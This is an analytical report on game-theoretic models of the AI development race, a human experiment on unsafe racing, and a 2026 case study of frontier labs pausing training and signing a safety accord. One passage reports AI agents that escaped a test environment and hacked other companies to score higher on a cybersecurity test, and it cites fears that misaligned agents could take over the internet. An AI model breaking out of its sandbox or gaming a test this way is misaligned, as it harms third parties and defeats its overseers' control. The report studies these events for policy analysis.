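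Rewards work less directly. A developer that uses its resources to speed up other Safe developers always does worse than a Safe developer that accepts the help and gives none. Rewarders therefore remain rare, but they can displace Unsafe developers before other Safe developers displace the rewarders. This requires the reward to speed up the partner more than it slows the rewarder. In one extreme example, the rewarder gives up 1.5 steps per round to give its partner 3, and the risk above which rewarders tend to beat Unsafe developers falls from 78% to 44%.

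In the innovation zone, strong and cheap sanctions reduced Unsafe play that would have made developers better off on average, while rewards did not. At a 10% risk, a developer earns 67.5 per round under mutual Unsafe play and 50 under mutual Safe play, so a blanket sanction that made everyone play Safe would cost the industry about a quarter of its earnings. The 2020 paper therefore recommends rewards where the risk is unknown and sanctions where it is known to be high. But the warning about over-regulation applies to technologies whose failures mostly hurt the companies that build them. If each setback cost the public nine times what a successful Unsafe developer earns, the public's expected loss at the same risk would be 67.5, which would cancel out the developer's expected earnings, and the blanket sanction would leave society much better off.

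The regulator has to estimate the risk before the technology exists. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this difficulty. Before each race, both developers can offer to sign a pledge to be Safe. If both sign and one breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes the violator. If one refuses to sign, there is no pledge, and the willing developer also plays Unsafe.

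If nobody breaks a pledge and signing doesn't reduce a developer's payoff, two signatories get 50 each. If either developer refuses to sign, each gets 75(1 − *p*). Signing is therefore more profitable when *p* is above 33%, the same range in which mutual Safe is better for the developers. Below 33%, refusing gives the higher payoff, and nobody punishes those who refuse. Copying alone can then produce the better outcome in each zone without developers measuring *p*. Sanctions are needed only against developers who sign and cheat, since they would otherwise get 150(1 − *p*) against an honest partner. In simulations, pledges greatly reduced Unsafe play in the dilemma zone and left it common in the innovation zone.

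The result depends on each race having only two developers. Two frontier companies that signed with each other would still be exposed to a third that had not. If they gave up their precautions whenever anyone refused to sign, a single refusal could end the arrangement. The pledge also does not help the public in the innovation zone, where developers would rather not sign.

### When some developers have more rivals than others

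In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. Using a regular grid, where everyone has four neighbours, hardly changed the results. There was much less Unsafe play in the dilemma zone on networks where a few developers, called hubs, have many neighbours and most have only a few.

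The likely reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub, which lowers an Unsafe hub's earnings and raises a Safe hub's. For example, with 20 neighbours and a risk of 50%, an Unsafe hub earns 1,500 per round while its neighbours are all Safe, but only 750 once they have copied it. A Safe hub whose neighbours have all copied it earns 1,000.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently Safe, starting with the most connected. In short races, converting the few most connected developers sharply reduced Unsafe play among the rest. In long races, converting only the single most connected developer (0.1% of the population) was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even where the model's measure of welfare favoured Unsafe.

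However, nearly all the benefit of unequal networks disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours. The hubs had been influential because their neighbours compared total earnings, and the hubs' totals included winnings from many races. A company that competes in 20 markets may look 20 times as successful, but it also has to pay for competing in all of them. The leading AI developers mostly compete with one another, so their industry looks more like the fully connected population, which has no hubs to convert. The results may be more relevant to the many smaller companies that copy the practices of a few large ones.

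### Natural selection or imitation

The basic model describes imitation, because the same 100 developers remain throughout and change what they do by copying one another. None of them closes, grows or founds another company. The model describes selection only if the population consists of strategies instead of developers. The supplement to *To regulate or not*, though, treats "natural selection/social learning" as one process, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes the outcomes in the innovation and compliance zones as selected by natural selection.

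Imitation is easier to reverse because every developer that used to be Safe is still in the industry and could switch back as soon as Safe looked profitable.

Imitation also requires information that selection does not. A careless company can outgrow a careful one even if nobody knows why, but rivals can copy its carelessness only if they can see that it is doing well and what it does differently. Release dates and revenue are fairly easy to observe, but how long a company spent testing its systems for rare dangers may not be. Rivals might then copy an early release without knowing how much testing preceded it.

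The model also requires many races, because developers compare average earnings and so have to see each strategy's results repeatedly, including how often it leads to a setback. This is reasonable for competition to dominate particular fields, such as medical imaging or translation, but it makes little sense for a single race to artificial general intelligence, where the prize would be gone before anyone could copy the winner. Developers in that race would have to rely on foresight or on habits from earlier, smaller races. Han and colleagues acknowledge that general intelligence would probably require solving several problems on different time scales, which their model doesn't cover.

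### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people played a short version of the race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company in one race against another participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the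 expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

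In any single round the game is Deadlock, because mutual Unsafe gives each player 2 points and mutual Safe gives each 1. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback changes this. Two players who are always Safe can each expect half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds, or 59 points. Two who are always Unsafe can each expect 50 + 18 = 68 points if there is no setback, and 68(1 − *p*) once the risk is included, where *p* is now the maximum risk. So mutual Safe is better only if *p* is above about 13%. A player who is always Unsafe against one who is always Safe can expect 121.6(1 − *p*) points, and the Safe player gets 5.4.

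| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If players must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between 13% and 51%. No group played at a risk in that range. At 10%, there was no dilemma because both players did better if both raced. At 60% and 90%, the difficulty was in trusting the other player to play Safe.

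### The predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would be Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The imitation model also predicts a change between these levels. With the experiment's payoffs, the rule that gave 78% in the original model puts the switch from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe at 66%. A player who calculates which of the two fixed strategies is better should also respond to the difference, choosing Safe at 60% only if the other player is at least 68% likely to be Safe, but at 90% if that likelihood is at least 3%.

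There was no difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

The other registered predictions were about attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to be Unsafe in the race, and the maximum risk did not affect this.

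Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that many participants began with Unsafe and then adjusted to their opponent, which their model had not predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two in a simple comparison. But they collected its data later, between November 2024 and July 2025, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. The three groups played at different times, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that the level of risk mattered.

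One reason may be that choosing Unsafe once added little risk in every group. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, this exposes the player to only a ninth of the maximum risk. The value of this strategy changes little between groups. It is worth about 109 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 103 when it is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

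### Responding to a rival

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how people reacted during the race. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen it. In their simplest estimate that included the opponent's last move, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

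The size of this effect is uncertain. For someone whose own last choice was Safe, a more detailed version of the same analysis puts the increase at 1.9 times. The registered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, puts it at 1.3 times and falls just short of statistical significance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because if one player habitually chooses Unsafe and the other retaliates, the first player's later choices will seem to follow the opponent's. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their figures do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

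The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had last chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. An analysis that didn't let the effect of a lead vary with previous choices also found slightly more Unsafe play among those ahead. The data are consistent with some people racing to catch up, but they don't show that falling behind generally makes people careless.

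Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis. Together, these factors explained only a small part of the variation in people's choices.

### What the fitted model adds

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model of imitation with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. As in the earlier models, members of a population copy those who earn more.

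When copying follows success closely, the model predicts very different behaviour in the three groups. Always Unsafe dominates at 10%, the copier that starts Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that starts Safe dominates at 90%, where Unsafe play falls almost to zero. Real participants played Unsafe more than half the time at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying depend only weakly on success, and random changes of strategy more frequent, before the model reproduced the general pattern of slightly more Unsafe play at 10% and little difference between the other two groups.

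This match is weak support for the model, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had behaved and then adjusted the settings to fit results from just three groups. Much of the match would also appear if everyone picked one of the four strategies at random. About half of all choices in a nine-round race would then be Unsafe, close to the observed 56%.

The assumption that players calculate their best strategy explains the data about as well as the assumption that they imitate. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the Nash equilibria of the four-strategy game and found the same pattern as in the imitation model, with Unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and the copier that starts Safe at 90%. Taken literally, this is as wrong as the model with close copying, since it predicts that everyone is Unsafe at 60% and nobody is at 90%. If players made enough mistakes and were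 uncertain enough about each other, calculation could also produce a weak response to risk.

The experiment could not have shown successful strategies spreading through a population, because each participant played one race against one opponent and never saw how other pairs had done. Copying an opponent's last move is a strategy within a game, and a far-sighted player might choose it to discourage exploitation. People often do this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that involve neither a race nor AI. So the finding that people respond to a rival's carelessness fits the multipolar trap at least as well as it fits selection.

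The existing data might show whether participants were retaliating or imitating. Participants who copy success should follow an Unsafe opponent only if that opponent has earned more, while those who retaliate or fear being overtaken should respond whether the opponent has earned more or less.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure instead of focusing on each developer's own risk. That may be good advice, but they acknowledge that competitive pressure was the same in every group, so they could not observe what happens when it falls. Participants also could not talk, sign a pledge or punish anyone who broke one, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. A direct test of the imitation model would let people run many races, show them how the most successful players had behaved, and then vary the size of the prize.

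## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI as a test

The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could not talk to each other, but in 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down. The competing accounts of the race imply different things about what they would do next. This is a rough test, since it covers a handful of companies over a few months and there is no way to see what would have happened without the public statements, but the companies were risking their own money and positions.

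### What each account predicts

A developer gives up almost nothing by calling for a slowdown, so the test needs a definition of slowing. In this report, a developer slows if it could have gone ahead with a training run, a release or other work that would have made its models more capable, but puts it off. Hiring an auditor may make AI safer, but it doesn't count as slowing by itself.

| Account | Prediction once developers say they want to slow | What would count against it |
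| --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | The talk continues and nobody gives up ground | A developer accepts a costly delay while its rivals carry on |
| Stag hunt | Little changes until developers have good evidence about each other, and then they slow together | Developers believe their rivals have slowed, and race anyway |
| Shared disaster risk | Developers slow as they come to see more danger, starting with the leader | Alarm rises and nobody slows |
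| Natural selection | Whoever slows loses customers, money and staff, and fewer companies copy it | Developers that slow keep growing as fast as the others for years |

The predictions overlap, since an outside observer cannot tell a stag hunt without trust from a prisoner's dilemma. The order of events can help distinguish the models. A developer that slows after seeing a rival slow is behaving as the stag hunt predicts, while one that slows after a frightening discovery, even though its rivals have not slowed, is behaving as the models of shared risk predict.

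### From a withdrawn promise to a public appeal

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Like Anthropic's warning in June, this argument is both a player's reason for racing and a forecast about selection.

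Then the dangers became more concrete. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it made its conditional offer to slow down or pause. In July OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the hack affected Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

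*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of the same month, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

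One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Such knowledge helps players cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the statement established only that many of a rival's scientists want the option of slowing down, and a developer deciding whether to slow needs to know whether the rival's management will use it.

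### Ten days in September

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it had said in August that it would hold back until the right safeguards were in place. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

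US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause the same day. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Bessent's objection combines a belief about China with a judgment of how bad defeat would be, and the judgment may matter more. If S drops to −9 in the earlier stag hunt with a threshold of one third (T, R, P and S of 3, 5, 1 and 0), because defeat would outweigh everything else, a country needs to be more than 83% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A government with those payoffs could prefer a mutual pause to a race and still refuse every pause that it couldn't verify almost perfectly. Bessent's words don't show whether he would want a pause that China was certain to keep, so they fit a prisoner's dilemma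 and a stag hunt equally well.

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's summary, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the next day, went further and called for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

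Amodei gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet. He does not want training to stop. He wants developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

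1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it made no such commitment about speed. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that he expected a developer that slowed down alone to lose some.

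Rivals responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but he isn't disinterested, because he also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic. Altman's offer carries more weight than Musk's agreement because he matched a specific step that outsiders could later check. But admitting evaluators would barely slow a developer, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma could have offered it too. Some critics suspected that the appeal was about market position.

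### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have both an internal team and an independent outsider check that the monitoring works, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

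The Accord sets no limit on the speed of development. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI launched products the same day that were designed to make AI more independent in everyday life.

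On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, for four of the Accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

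If all six companies meet the deadlines, this will show that rivals can adopt the same precautions when these demand little of them, but not that they can hold back together, because nobody asked them to. A missed deadline would be more informative, since it would mean that a company would not keep even an undemanding promise that its rivals were keeping.

The auditors might in time provide the assurance that players in a stag hunt need, but under the Accord they check whether a company's controls work, not whether it is training faster than it said it would. They also send their reports to the company's own directors. A rival wondering whether it is safe to slow down would therefore learn little from them.

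### What the developers delayed

Two companies have described real delays. OpenAI set out its own in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. Amodei announced Anthropic's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
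| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work on security and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Many tasks still on hold on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules |
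| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales of its existing models |

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, before a model learns specific tasks. *Reinforcement learning* is a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its pauses and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Yet Astra came out 27 days after the warning of 7 August. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the warning delayed the release, but it can't have been more than those 27 days.

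Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. Amodei's stated aim was to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety work. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists paused model launches as another voluntary step.

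Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He says Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. But the September essay argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of one to two years.

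The delay is also hard to verify. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the pause for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. The suspicion is reasonable because outsiders never saw the original schedule. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could settle the question if they had access to the planning documents from before November.

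Model releases did not visibly slow that autumn. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in the middle of the month, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). These releases are consistent with the delays because developers had trained the models earlier. Any gap left by Anthropic's postponed run will appear some time in 2027.

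### Did anyone give up ground?

Interpreted strictly, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma predicts that nobody slows without compensation. That prediction failed when OpenAI stopped valuable training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed its next model, both without any guarantee that others would do the same.

OpenAI's case is the weaker evidence. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and any business whose product does that has reason to fix it, whatever its competitors are doing. OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, also required it to slow work on Astra until the safeguards were ready. Companies are least likely to use competition as an excuse for failures like this one, where the harm is visible and the victims are identifiable.

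Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to fit into a prisoner's dilemma. It would fit if the company gained more in prestige, recruits or influence over future laws than it lost by waiting. That may have happened, but nobody measured those gains beforehand.

A looser version of the prisoner's dilemma fits these events much better. Developers accepted delays of weeks when some of their own leaders thought years would be useful, and they readily agreed to audits that carried no penalties. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The alleged lobbying is only weak evidence, because a company that wanted to keep the option of defecting would prefer voluntary audits to compulsory ones, but so would a company that disliked the details of those bills.

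### Restraint and alarm

The timing fits the models of shared disaster risk. OpenAI paused after its agents escaped, and again after tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks. Amodei called for pacing after the escape and after AI research began to speed up. Neither company waited for a rival to move first.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also predicts that the leader will wait while the followers race to catch up. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Anthropic, which had put off its next pretraining run, was therefore in front, while third-placed Google had released four models in seven weeks. This fits the prediction well, but a Google model with restricted access had topped the same index in late October, so the November ranking may be weak evidence of who led when Anthropic made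 its decision.

The size of the response is harder to judge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is only about 1% a year, and in the earlier illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing was the only equilibrium below 5% a year. If the same 10% fell within two years, it would be slightly over 5% a year, and pacing would become possible. Smaller disasters that could ruin a developer would add to the annual risk. Even very worried people can therefore have a selfish reason to race, and fears about the next six months, like Amodei's about the internet, should slow a company more than larger fears about the next decade.

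A developer may also slow down without trusting anyone, if it thinks the time will make its own model safer. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good would then be a mistake. But suppose a six-week delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%. Without the delay, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. With the delay, it is at least as high if the extra work raises Anthropic's own figure from 80% to at least 85%. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a short delay can make sense to a developer that would never pause indefinitely.

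Amodei's stated position is similar. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A high enough estimate of the danger would therefore outweigh the pressure to race, but his own estimate is not that high.

As far as outsiders can tell, alarm did not slow every company. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, and employees of Google and Meta signed the July statement, but the only documented delays are at OpenAI and Anthropic. Public statements don't show whether the other companies see less danger, have less of a lead to give up, or have slowed privately.

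### Whether assurance changed conduct

The stag hunt's prediction has hardly been tested. It concerns what developers do once they have good evidence that the others are slowing, and in 2026 they had very little. The companies were only beginning to let evaluators in that autumn, and there was no institution to tell developers about each other's training schedules.

The closest thing to a response to assurance was Altman's offer of evaluator access, made the same day as Anthropic's. It shows that a rival will quickly match a step that requires little sacrifice and is easy to check. Anthropic's delay might also have been a response to OpenAI's summer pauses, but it came about three months later, and Amodei did not mention them when he explained it.

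Anthropic also did not use its delay to draw others in. Amodei announced it only after the original starting date in November had arrived. In a stag hunt, a developer that hoped its rivals would join would have announced the plan beforehand and invited them to match it. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Earlier that month, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an extremely strong case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). That standard would apply to each developer regardless of what its rivals did, so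 it is closer to the logic of shared risk than to a stag hunt.

The response of OpenAI and Google before Anthropic resumes is a better test, though it may not be decisive. If they match the delay, it becomes very hard to defend describing the race as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If they race ahead, it could still be a stag hunt, because one careful developer may be too few, as in the earlier example with five developers.

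### Whether slowing cost the companies anything

If selection operates among AI developers, the companies that slowed should lose ground. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had visibly done so by December. Within about two months of pausing training, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. Anthropic, whose chief executive was the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, went public in November.

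These successes are weak evidence against selection, because investors and customers were rewarding models that the companies had built before they slowed. They also don't show whether either company's share of the industry rose or fell. To tell whether slowing hurt the companies, one would have to compare them with similar ones that did not slow, and there are hardly any.

Staff may respond sooner than customers. Coxon's resignation is a small example of selection inside a company, since each worried researcher who leaves makes the remaining workforce slightly less worried on average. Amodei describes pressure in the opposite direction. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right,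 competitors copy the careful developer, which is the reverse of the usual prediction.

The adoption of outside evaluators fits Amodei's description. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, OpenAI did the same that day, and by the end of the month six companies had promised some form of independent assessment. The six-week delay was not copied as widely in its first days. Developers may copy precautions that improve their reputation and take little time, but not those that slow them down. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company's example works, and the White House may have contributed more to the Accord than Anthropic's recruits did.

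Selection among developers explains very little of what changed in 2026. All six companies that signed the Accord in September sent representatives to the December meeting. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February, asked for a way to pause in June and delayed its own training in November, all under the same chief executive. The industry became less cautious in some ways and more cautious in others because people in existing companies changed their minds. A policy that a company can reverse twice in ten months is also too unstable to work well as an inherited trait.

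None of this rules out selection over a longer period. Suppose that careful and careless developers each make up half of an industry, and the careless ones grow faster by 10 percentage points a year. After three months, the careful developers' share would be 49.4%, a change that one large contract or popular release could easily hide. After ten years, it would be 27%. With only six companies, the careless developers' advantage might be hard to distinguish from luck even after several years.

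Selection among working practices could become visible sooner, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a convenient example to track. Other developers may adopt the wait, or Anthropic may shorten it the first time a rival releases a better model during those 14 days.

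## What each account implies for agreements and enforcement

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of the pressure to keep pace. If a new model made research 20% faster than its predecessor, a 90-day wait would set a developer back by 15 days for each new model, and a 14-day wait by just over two. If a law made every developer wait 90 days, each would still lose the 15 days, but none would fall behind a rival by waiting. The law would need a large enough penalty and would have to cover the right developers. The multipolar trap and natural selection accounts have the same implications for the penalty but different ones for which developers the law must cover.

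### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a regulator fines developers for being Unsafe in the 5-3-1-0 game. Let F be the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. T falls from 5 to 5 − F, and P falls from 1 to 1 − F. R and S stay at 3 and 0 because Safe developers pay nothing. Safe becomes the best reply to an Unsafe rival once F is above 1, and the best reply to a Safe rival once F is above 2.

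If earnings determine growth, the replicator equation for the share *x* of Safe developers becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(F − 1 − *x*)

so Safe gains ground whenever its share is below F − 1.

| Expected fine | T, R, P, S | Game | Two developers who choose | A large industry under selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both Unsafe | Safe dies out |
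| 1.5 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Chicken | One Safe, one Unsafe | Half end up Safe |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Harmony | Both Safe | Safe takes over |

The thresholds of 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so a regulator that knew the payoffs could set the fine without knowing whether developers plan ahead, copy each other or grow at different rates. It would still need to know how dangerous the technology was, since Han and colleagues found that a blanket sanction can harm developers more than it helps them when the risk is low.

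The effect of a penalty depends on who bears it. Under the trap account, the threat of prison might persuade a chief executive to be careful even if the company would lose nothing. Under selection, jailing the executive achieves little if the company keeps its lead and the next executive uses the same methods. A fine may not slow the company either if investors replace the money. Losing a product launch, a government contract or access to computing power slows the company directly, so those penalties work under either account.

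Fines on frontier developers would also have to be very large. If skipping precautions added 1% to the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, and inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $28 billion to remove the incentive. Blocking a careless model from release avoids having to set an amount, because the developer loses whatever the model would have earned. In the game, a block that wipes out the whole payoff of 5 deters a developer with a Safe rival if it happens more than 40% of the time.

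### A competitor outside the agreement

An Unsafe developer, perhaps a foreign company, may be beyond the regulator's reach. If F is above 2, the covered developers stay Safe even when they compete against it, because they get 0 by being Safe and would get less than −1 by being Unsafe. But the outsider earns 5 against each of them, while they earn only 3 against one another.

If outsiders make up a share *u* of a large industry, covered developers earn 3(1 − *u*) on average and outsiders earn 5 − 4*u*, a difference of 2 − *u*. The fine doesn't affect either average because all covered developers are Safe. Outsiders therefore have the same advantage that Unsafe developers had over Safe ones before the fine, and they spread as fast as they would without the law. If a developer that earns 1 grows about 2.7-fold in two years, outsiders would go from 1% of the industry to 10% in about two and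 a half years, and to 90% about six years later.

A regulator that misses half of all violations at random can make up for this by doubling the fine, but no fine is large enough to make up for half of the developers being exempt.

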